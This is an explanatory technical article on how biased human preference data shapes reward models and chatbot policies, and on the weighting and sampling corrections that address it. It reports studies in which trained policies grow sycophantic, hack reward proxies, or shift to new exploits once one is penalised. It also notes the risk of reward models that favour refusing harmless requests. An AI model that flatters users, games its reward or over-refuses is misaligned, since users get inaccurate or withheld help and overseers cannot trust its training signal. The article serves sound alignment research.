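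Under strong optimisation, a few very high rewards can outweigh the average. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example, and the numbers here are added to illustrate it. Suppose half of the responses agree with a user's mistake, and each has a reward of 1. The other half correct the mistake; 99% of these have a reward of 0, and 1% are excellent and have a reward of 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, and optimisation at strength 0.5 raises its share of responses from 50% to 60%. At strength 2, its share falls to 3%, because most responses are then excellent corrections. A few extremely high rewards for agreement could have the reverse effect, so a small test with weak optimisation may be a misleading guide to a full training run.

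The theorem depends on which traits go with high rewards, even if the reward model doesn't respond to those traits. Suppose a reward model ignores lists but gives complete answers a reward of 1 and other answers 0. Half of the base policy's answers contain lists, and 70% of those are complete, compared with 40% of the others. At strength 1, the share with lists rises from 50% to 57%. At higher strengths it never goes above 64%, because once nearly all answers are complete, lists bring no further advantage. If lists themselves earned reward, their share would approach 100%.

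In this example, a controlled edit would show no preference for lists, but the policy would still write more of them. Something similar may have happened in the planted-bias study. The baseline reward model had almost no preference for lists in edited pairs, yet the policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with it used lists more often than before. The extra goodbyes in the Meta AI experiment could have come from a direct reward for goodbyes, a reward for the warm tone that accompanied them, or both.

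Developers can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-N, which means sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance formula for this method, based on each response's rank instead of its reward. In the extreme case where 20% of responses have a trait and all of them outscore the rest, the selected response has the trait 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen.

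### From raters' bias to the policy

Shapira and colleagues connect this to the feedback through mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They average, across these pairs, the log-odds that people choose the agreeing response. If people's choices satisfy the Bradley-Terry assumption and data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward for agreement minus the mean reward for correction, so a positive average means that weak optimisation increases sycophancy.

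The learned reward can favour correction on average even when agreement wins most comparisons, because it reflects the average log-odds rather than the overall win rate. Suppose the agreeing response wins 70% of the time in four fifths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining fifth, where agreement would be outrageous. Agreement then wins 56% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.24, so the learned reward favours correction on average. If the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, the learned reward is guaranteed to share the bias in the choices only if that bias is larger than the reward model's error on mixed pairs.

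Raters may favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief because agreement seems kind, or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, as they do on public voting sites and with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A developer could test this by having other raters judge the same pairs, but the paper doesn't include this test. OpenAI's belief that thumbs ratings had amplified sycophancy in the GPT-4o update fits the conjecture but is only a weak test of it.

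The paper measures the reward gap directly, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 128 responses, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses written to support the user had the higher average reward. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

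These reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. The measured gaps may also partly reflect style, since a model told to support the user may write more warmly or confidently. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment.

They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour by applying best-of-N to a different model's responses with increasing numbers of samples. Sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and decreased on the others. Some match was likely because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. More usefully, gaps measured on one model's responses also predicted the direction of change for another's. A policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but this comparison alone doesn't identify the cause.

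The planted-bias study is a better test of the whole sequence from data to policy, because the researchers knew which bias they had added. Training a policy on scores from the reward model with extra bold-text data increased bold text more than training on the baseline reward model's scores. A policy that kept generating new responses for the reward model to score had about as strong a format bias after 20,000 prompts as one trained once on responses to 60,000 prompts, and its bias grew with further rounds. Each round makes the trait more common in the responses used for the next round.

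### When developers remove one proxy

If a developer reduces the reward for one proxy, the policy still moves towards whatever else scores well. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word). The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The experiment used one policy and one reward model, with four runs for each size of penalty.

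Retraining the reward model on known exploits can have a similar result. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a new reward model for a clinical task on pairs of responses, one preferred and one showing at least one known exploit. When they trained a policy against it, an independent quality score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits they found in this run differed from those with the original reward model.

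A fixed set of test comparisons may not reveal such a change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another proxy and an overcorrection can give identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in it. The three outcomes differ in the responses that the newly trained policy writes, so a developer has to check those responses for changes in other traits as well as the targeted one.

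## Collecting and weighting feedback so that selection can be corrected

To correct for selection, developers need to know how likely each judgement was to enter the training data. They know this exactly when they set the probabilities themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a randomised experiment as the gold standard, with developers allocating prompts and response pairs at random across a representative population. Most feedback comes from more convenient sources, but developers can add some random sampling to almost any collection.

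### Random sampling and random assignment

A random sample can include some kinds of prompt at higher rates than others. Suppose one user request in 1,000 is dangerous. A simple random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about ten dangerous ones, but sampling dangerous prompts at 100 times the rate of others would raise that to about 900. If the developer records both rates, anyone who wants the data to reflect ordinary traffic can later give each dangerous prompt a hundredth of the weight of any other.

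Developers can choose raters in the same way, from a list that covers the target population, and then assign prompts to them at random. Random assignment removes the confounding caused by people judging answers to their own prompts. If developers reassign only some of the prompts, most judgements still come from people who understand the question.

When a product relies on volunteered feedback, the most useful addition is a survey of a random sample of users. In the earlier example with thumbs buttons, 80% of users liked an answer, but dissatisfied users were four times as likely to vote, so the votes split evenly. If the developer asks 1,000 random users whether they were satisfied and all of them reply, the estimate will be close to 80%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

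Suppose a developer asks 1,000 users whether they are satisfied, and 600 reply, 480 of them satisfied. The share of satisfied users in the whole sample is at least 48%, if everyone who didn't reply was dissatisfied, and at most 88%, if they were all satisfied. With only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the range is much wider, from about 1% to 99%, because only 1.6% of users press either button. Survey researchers narrow the range by drawing a random sample of the people who didn't reply and trying harder to reach them, for instance by offering money. If the developer gets answers from a random 40 of the 400 silent users, each answer represents ten of those users.

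The developer can also use the solicited answers to correct the volunteered ones. The odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1 among the users who were asked and 1 to 1 among the volunteered thumbs ratings, so s1/s0, the ratio of the two inclusion probabilities, is 1/4. The developer can then correct for selection on the choice as before, by adding ln(1/4), or −1.39, to the predicted log-odds during training. The ratio probably differs between factual answers and emotional conversations, so the developer has to estimate it separately for each. People may also be more polite when asked directly than when pressing a button, which would make the solicited satisfaction rate too high.

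### Pairs that differ in one feature

An edited pair consists of a response and a copy in which the developer has changed a single feature, such as its length. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, everything the two versions share cancels, and the log-odds of choosing the edited version equal the effect of that change. With 400 judgements that split about evenly, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a true effect of zero from the false length bonus of 0.41 in the earlier examples.

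Suppose a developer estimates a length bonus of 0.5 from ordinary comparisons, but only 0.1 from edited pairs judged by a representative group. Most of the bonus comes from selection or from something correlated with length, and the developer can add the edited pairs to the training data to reduce the bonus. Edited pairs don't remove errors in judging, because people who misread short answers may also misread the short version of an edited pair.

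Kobalczyk and van der Schaar don't test such pairs on human raters. The closest evidence is from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used edited counterexamples to weaken several of the reward models' preferences. They decided in advance that the version with the feature was worse, whereas a developer who lets people judge the pairs can also find out that people like the feature.

An edit can change more than the intended feature, so a developer can also include pairs in which the editor rewrote a response without changing its length. If people consistently prefer the original, the editing itself affects their choices.

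### Inverse-probability weighting

When some judgements were more likely than others to enter the data, a developer can give the unlikely ones more weight. Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of judgement i, and ℓᵢ its contribution to the training loss. Let Rᵢ be 1 if the judgement is in the data and 0 if it is not. On average Rᵢ equals πᵢ, so

E[ Rᵢ · ℓᵢ / πᵢ ] = ℓᵢ.

Weighting each recorded judgement by 1/π, where π is its probability of inclusion, cancels that probability in the expected loss. The weighted loss on the recorded data therefore has the same expected value as the loss on the complete data. A judgement with a one in ten chance of inclusion counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for the similar judgements that are missing on average. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) uses the same estimator to learn from the pairs of people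 that a matching service chose to show. It states that the result is unbiased if the probabilities are correct and none of them is zero.

Suppose experts are 20% of a chatbot's users but supply 60% of the labels. 80% of experts and 30% of other users prefer a technical answer to a plain one. Among 1,000 labels, 480 from experts and 120 from others favour the technical answer, so it wins 60% of the time and gets a reward 0.41 higher than the plain answer's.

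The developer may not know the exact inclusion probabilities, but only their ratio matters once the weights are scaled to average one. Each group's weight is its share of users divided by its share of labels. For experts this is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, and for others it is 0.8/0.4, or 2. The weighted win rate is

(480 × 1/3 + 120 × 2) / 1,000 = 40%,

which is the true figure for the population. The technical answer's reward is now 0.41 below the plain answer's, so the correction reverses their order.

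Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few labels now have a large influence. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,667, so the effective sample size is 600. The 1,000 unbalanced labels give about as much information as 600 from a representative sample. The loss grows quickly as a group becomes rarer in the data. If experts supplied 90% of the labels, the effective sample size would be 155.

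That calculation also shows why it helps to assign some questions at random. In an earlier example, doctors made up 20% of raters but wrote 90% of the questions about drug interactions. If people judge only answers to their own questions, reweighting the labels to match the population leaves an effective sample of 16% of the labels. If the developer sends a fifth of the questions to random raters, the share of labels from people other than doctors rises from 10% to 24%, and the effective sample rises to 37%. The randomly assigned labels also show whether people who never ask about drug interactions judge differently from the few who do.

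Weights of this kind compensate for missing judgements. A developer may need to combine them with the weights that Procaccia and colleagues apply to near-duplicate responses, which limit the influence of repetition.

### Selection that weights can't correct

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is absent from the data. If all the labels in the example come from experts, the technical answer wins 80% of the time under any weights. The true figure could be anywhere from 16%, if nobody else prefers the technical answer, to 96%, if everybody else does.

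Weights also fail if the decision to respond depends on an opinion that the developer hasn't recorded. Suppose non-experts who prefer the technical answer are twice as likely to respond as non-experts who prefer the plain one. The technical answer then wins 46% of non-experts' recorded choices instead of 30%. Weighting by expertise gives it 53% overall, which puts the wrong answer ahead. As with other selection on the choice, the developer can't detect the problem from the labels alone.

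A developer can at least calculate how strong such a tendency would have to be to change the conclusion, which epidemiologists call a sensitivity analysis. The original result was 40% for the technical answer. If people outside the expert group who like the plain answer were 1.7 times as likely to respond as those who like the technical one, the true figure would be 50%. A ratio of 1.7 would be surprising among paid raters who finish nearly every task, but not among users who rate one answer in a thousand.

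Weighting can therefore leave a large error even when the developer has recorded something relevant. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports an example from AI testing, in which researchers measured how often language models complied with interventions on their written reasoning. The true rate, over all problems, was 51%, but the rate over the problems that the models had solved was about 58%. The researchers weighted the solved problems by the number of reasoning steps, because models solved fewer of the long ones. This removed only 23% to 34% of the gap, depending on how they estimated the probabilities used in the weighting. Among problems of the same length, the solved ones must still have differed from the rest.

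Weighting also can't correct wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated user reactions, they also tried standard inverse-probability weighting, counting every silent user as dissatisfied. On the HelpSteer dataset, the weighted reward model explained 6% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12% for an uncorrected model. Weighting made almost no difference on UltraFeedback and helped slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF.

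### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of weighting, a developer can fill in the missing judgements with predictions. This fails if the predictions are wrong, just as weighting fails if the probabilities are wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines the two, and gives the right answer if either is correct. Let y be a recorded choice, m the predicted probability of that choice and w its weight. The estimate is

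average of m over the target population + average of w · (y − m) over the recorded data.

In the example with experts, suppose the developer has the right weights but a useless prediction of 50% for everyone. Experts choose the technical answer 30 points more often than predicted, and the others choose it 20 points less often. The correction for the experts is 0.6 × 1/3 × 30, which adds 6 points, and the correction for the others is 0.4 × 2 × (−20), which subtracts 16. The estimate is 50 + 6 − 16 = 40%, which is correct.

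If the predictions are right, at 80% and 30%, but the developer gives every label a weight of one, the estimate is again 40%, because the average prediction over the population is 40% and the prediction errors average zero in each group. If the predictions and weights are both wrong, with predictions of 50% and equal weights, the estimate is 60%, the same as in the raw data. In general, the remaining bias depends on the product of the error in the predictions and the error in the weights, so it can be small even when both are only roughly right.

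Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this to estimate the average rating people would give a system's responses when the available raters are unrepresentative and some drop out. To predict human ratings better, they ask a language model to rate each response as a person with given characteristics would. They use its ratings as one more input to the prediction, so the imitation doesn't have to be accurate.

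The researchers compared methods on one fully synthetic dataset and two partly real ones. The PRISM version used real conversations, with ratings from an AI instead of people. The DICES version used real people's ratings of how harmful conversations were. They controlled how far the raters and conversations differed from the target, and how many raters dropped out. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average, which should be 95% of the time.

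| Method | Synthetic data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Prediction alone | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust, probabilities estimated separately | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The last two rows differ in how the researchers obtained the weights. Each weight is a ratio between how common a kind of rater and text is in the target population and how likely the rater is to finish. Estimating the two quantities separately from text and then dividing magnifies the errors, so Guerdan and colleagues trained a model to estimate the ratio directly.

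Weighting alone could be worse than no correction. On PRISM's 100-point scale, its average error was 25 points, compared with 1.3 for the simple average and 0.5 for the best method. A likely reason is that the formula divides by the number of raters instead of the total weight, so weights that are too small on average pull the estimate down. Dividing by the total weight, as in the example with experts, avoids this error.

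All of these methods assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations. Double robustness therefore doesn't protect against bias when people's decision to respond depends on an unrecorded opinion. The study also estimated average ratings, which is easier than training a reward model on them. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a doubly robust reward model did worse than the uncorrected one on two of three datasets, again with silence counted as dislike.

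Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use the idea in training itself, for a different kind of selection. The responses in a preference dataset come from some earlier model, and the developer wants to know how often people would prefer the responses of a new policy. Xu and colleagues predict these preferences with a preference model, then correct the prediction with the recorded choices. Each correction has a weight of

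probability of the response under the new policy / probability under the model that wrote it.

With enough data, the result is right if the developer has either an accurate preference model or an accurate account of how the responses were generated. The researchers tested this on generated film reviews, where they knew that the new policy should win 68.1% of comparisons. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, replaced the model that wrote the reviews with an earlier version, or did both. The error became small as the data grew when they made only one replacement, but it hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons when they made both.

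They then trained policies to maximise the estimated win rate. For summaries of Reddit posts, an AI judge preferred their policy to those from seven variants of direct preference optimization in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On HH-RLHF, a version using an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model beat standard reinforcement learning with the same reward model 57% of the time, and roughly matched direct preference optimization. To keep training stable, the researchers capped very large weights, which adds some bias but reduces variance.

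This method corrects for which responses people saw but takes their recorded choices as given, so if experts supply 60% of the labels, the policy will learn mostly from experts. A natural next step would be to weight the raters as well, but that would require data on who they are.

### What a dataset should document and what sampling costs

Guerdan and colleagues built their simulations because few datasets record both raters' characteristics and who failed to finish. Where losses are recorded, they are not negligible. DICES excluded 19 of 123 raters for failing attention checks, and 104 of PRISM's 1,500 participants completed a background survey but never rated anything.

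PRISM's order of questions is worth copying. Participants described themselves before they began rating, so researchers can compare those who dropped out with those who stayed. With 6.9% of participants missing, a recorded share of 60% could be anywhere from 55.9% to 62.8% among everyone who started. But even an error of two or three points can matter in a large dataset, because the confidence interval may be narrower than that.

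Survey organisations usually publish how they drew a sample, how many people they approached, how many replied, the exact question wording and how they calculated any weights. Documentation for preference data also has to cover the responses being compared and the filtering.

| Stage | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Source, sampling rate for each kind of prompt, prompts that nobody rated | Reweighting to another mix of requests |
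| Response pairs | Models and settings, rule for choosing pairs, discarded pairs | Checking which preferences the data can measure |
| Raters | Method of recruitment, anonymous identifier, relevant characteristics, refusals and dropouts | Weighting by group, and telling stable disagreement from inconsistency |
| Choices | Instructions, order on the screen, ties, repeated judgements | Estimating errors |
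| Filtering | Every rule, with the labels it removed or changed | Correcting for the filter or undoing it |

Most of this information is easy to store when the feedback is collected and impossible to reconstruct later. The main exception is raters' characteristics, because detailed records can identify a person. Broad categories protect raters' privacy better but leave more differences within each group that weighting can't correct.

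A convenient sample can cost more than a representative one that gives the same precision. Suppose each comparison takes three minutes, and experts earn $90 an hour and everyone else $28, the two ends of Community Alignment's pay range. An expert's label then costs $4.50 and anyone else's $1.40. The 1,000 labels in the example, 600 of them from experts, cost $3,260 and have an effective sample size of 600. A representative sample of 600 labels, with 120 from experts, costs $1,212. The extra expert labels are worth paying for only if the developer also wants to know what experts in particular prefer.

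### Repairing labels and reward models afterwards

Many developers inherit data that somebody else collected without such records. They can still change individual labels or alter the finished reward model.

To counter the strong preference against refusals in LMArena's votes, Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs where their refusal feature was strongest, then retrained their small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, which includes mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

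The repair requires an analysis to find the feature and someone to read the examples, but no new annotation. Even after the repair, the reward model gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. Since nearly all the changed labels favour refusing, a developer should check whether the reward model now scores refusing harmless requests above answering them.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) alter the reward model while it is scoring and leave the data unchanged. They target five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the wording of the prompt. For each feature, they find the neurons (the network's internal units) whose activity rises or falls with it most consistently across 500 benchmark examples. When the model scores a new response, they replace each of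 these neurons' activity with its median value. These neurons then have the same values for any two responses, so a difference in length, for example, can no longer affect the reward through them.

Shinoda and colleagues compared this with two existing length corrections. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the estimate. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark where the correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy questions and the plainer style in the hard ones.

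| Reward model | Correction | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| | Fixed length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| | Estimated length effect | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| | Neurons set to medians | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX (7 billion parameters) | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| | Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
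| | Estimated length effect | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| | Neurons set to medians | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The length corrections improve accuracy on hard questions but reduce it on easy ones. Changing neurons mostly avoids the loss on easy questions but has a much smaller effect. It improved GRM a little on hard questions and made FsfairX slightly worse. A fixed penalty, which takes one line of code, had the best overall accuracy for FsfairX and tied for the best for GRM.

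The researchers also used each reward model to label data for training chatbots. For a Llama chatbot trained with GRM's labels, the intervention raised the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 37.5% to 41.9%, slightly above the 40.6% achieved with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For a Gemma chatbot trained with GRM's labels, the intervention raised the adjusted rate by only 0.4 points and lowered the unadjusted rate by 0.6 points.

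The gains with FsfairX are harder to explain. The chatbots trained on its labels improved by about two points, yet FsfairX preferred the longer response about as often after the intervention (63.4%) as before it (63.2%), and its preference for bold text didn't fall either. Either the intervention helped in some other way or the gains are partly chance.

The method takes little compute because it requires no retraining. It changes 1.7% of GRM's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's. But the developer has to name the unwanted features in advance and decide how many neurons to change for each. The researchers tried 100 of the 16,807 combinations they considered, using labelled examples from one of the benchmarks on which they later tested the reward models. They kept the test examples separate.

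### Correcting selection or overriding a preference

Weighting and relabelling can both raise a benchmark score, but they should be judged by different standards. Weighting is meant to estimate what the target population would have chosen, so a developer can check the result by collecting votes from more people in that population. Relabelling refusals replaces what voters chose with what the developer wants. A visitor who asked for something unsafe and voted for the response that provided it may have accurately recorded a real preference, although Movva and colleagues call the original votes "misaligned".

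Part of the preference against refusals may still come from selection, because LMArena's visitors choose to take part and judge answers to their own requests. Suppose refusals win 10% of the votes on a set of unsafe requests, but would win 40% if a representative sample judged the same pairs. Correcting for selection would change the log-odds of choosing the refusal from −2.2 to −0.4, whereas swapping every label would change them to +2.2. Evidence about sampling can't justify the further change from −0.4 to +2.2, which is the developer's decision.

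Other reasons can, such as the danger to third parties who had no vote. That argument is strong for instructions that help someone commit violence but weaker for sexual role-play between a chatbot and a consenting adult, which Movva and colleagues also count among the potentially unsafe preferences in the votes.

People also prefer some of the stylistic features that reward models score highly, such as list-like structure. Before suppressing bold text or separate paragraphs, a developer should therefore check whether readers find them useful, for example with edited pairs.

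Relabelling can also change public model rankings based on the same votes. Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's scores with the swapped labels, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 66%, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The adjusted ranking may be a better guide for a company choosing a safe model, but it no longer measures which answers visitors preferred.

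Developers can keep the two kinds of change apart. They can leave the votes as they are and add a separate safety reward, as Meta did in its experiment with hearts, so that the weight on safety is an explicit number that others can examine. They can also have three representative raters judge each of the 1,000 pairs before swapping any labels, which would cost $4,200 to $13,500 at $1.40 to $4.50 per label. The new judgements would show how much of the preference against refusals remains when the judges are not the people who made the requests. If developers do swap labels, they should publish the original vote beside the replacement.
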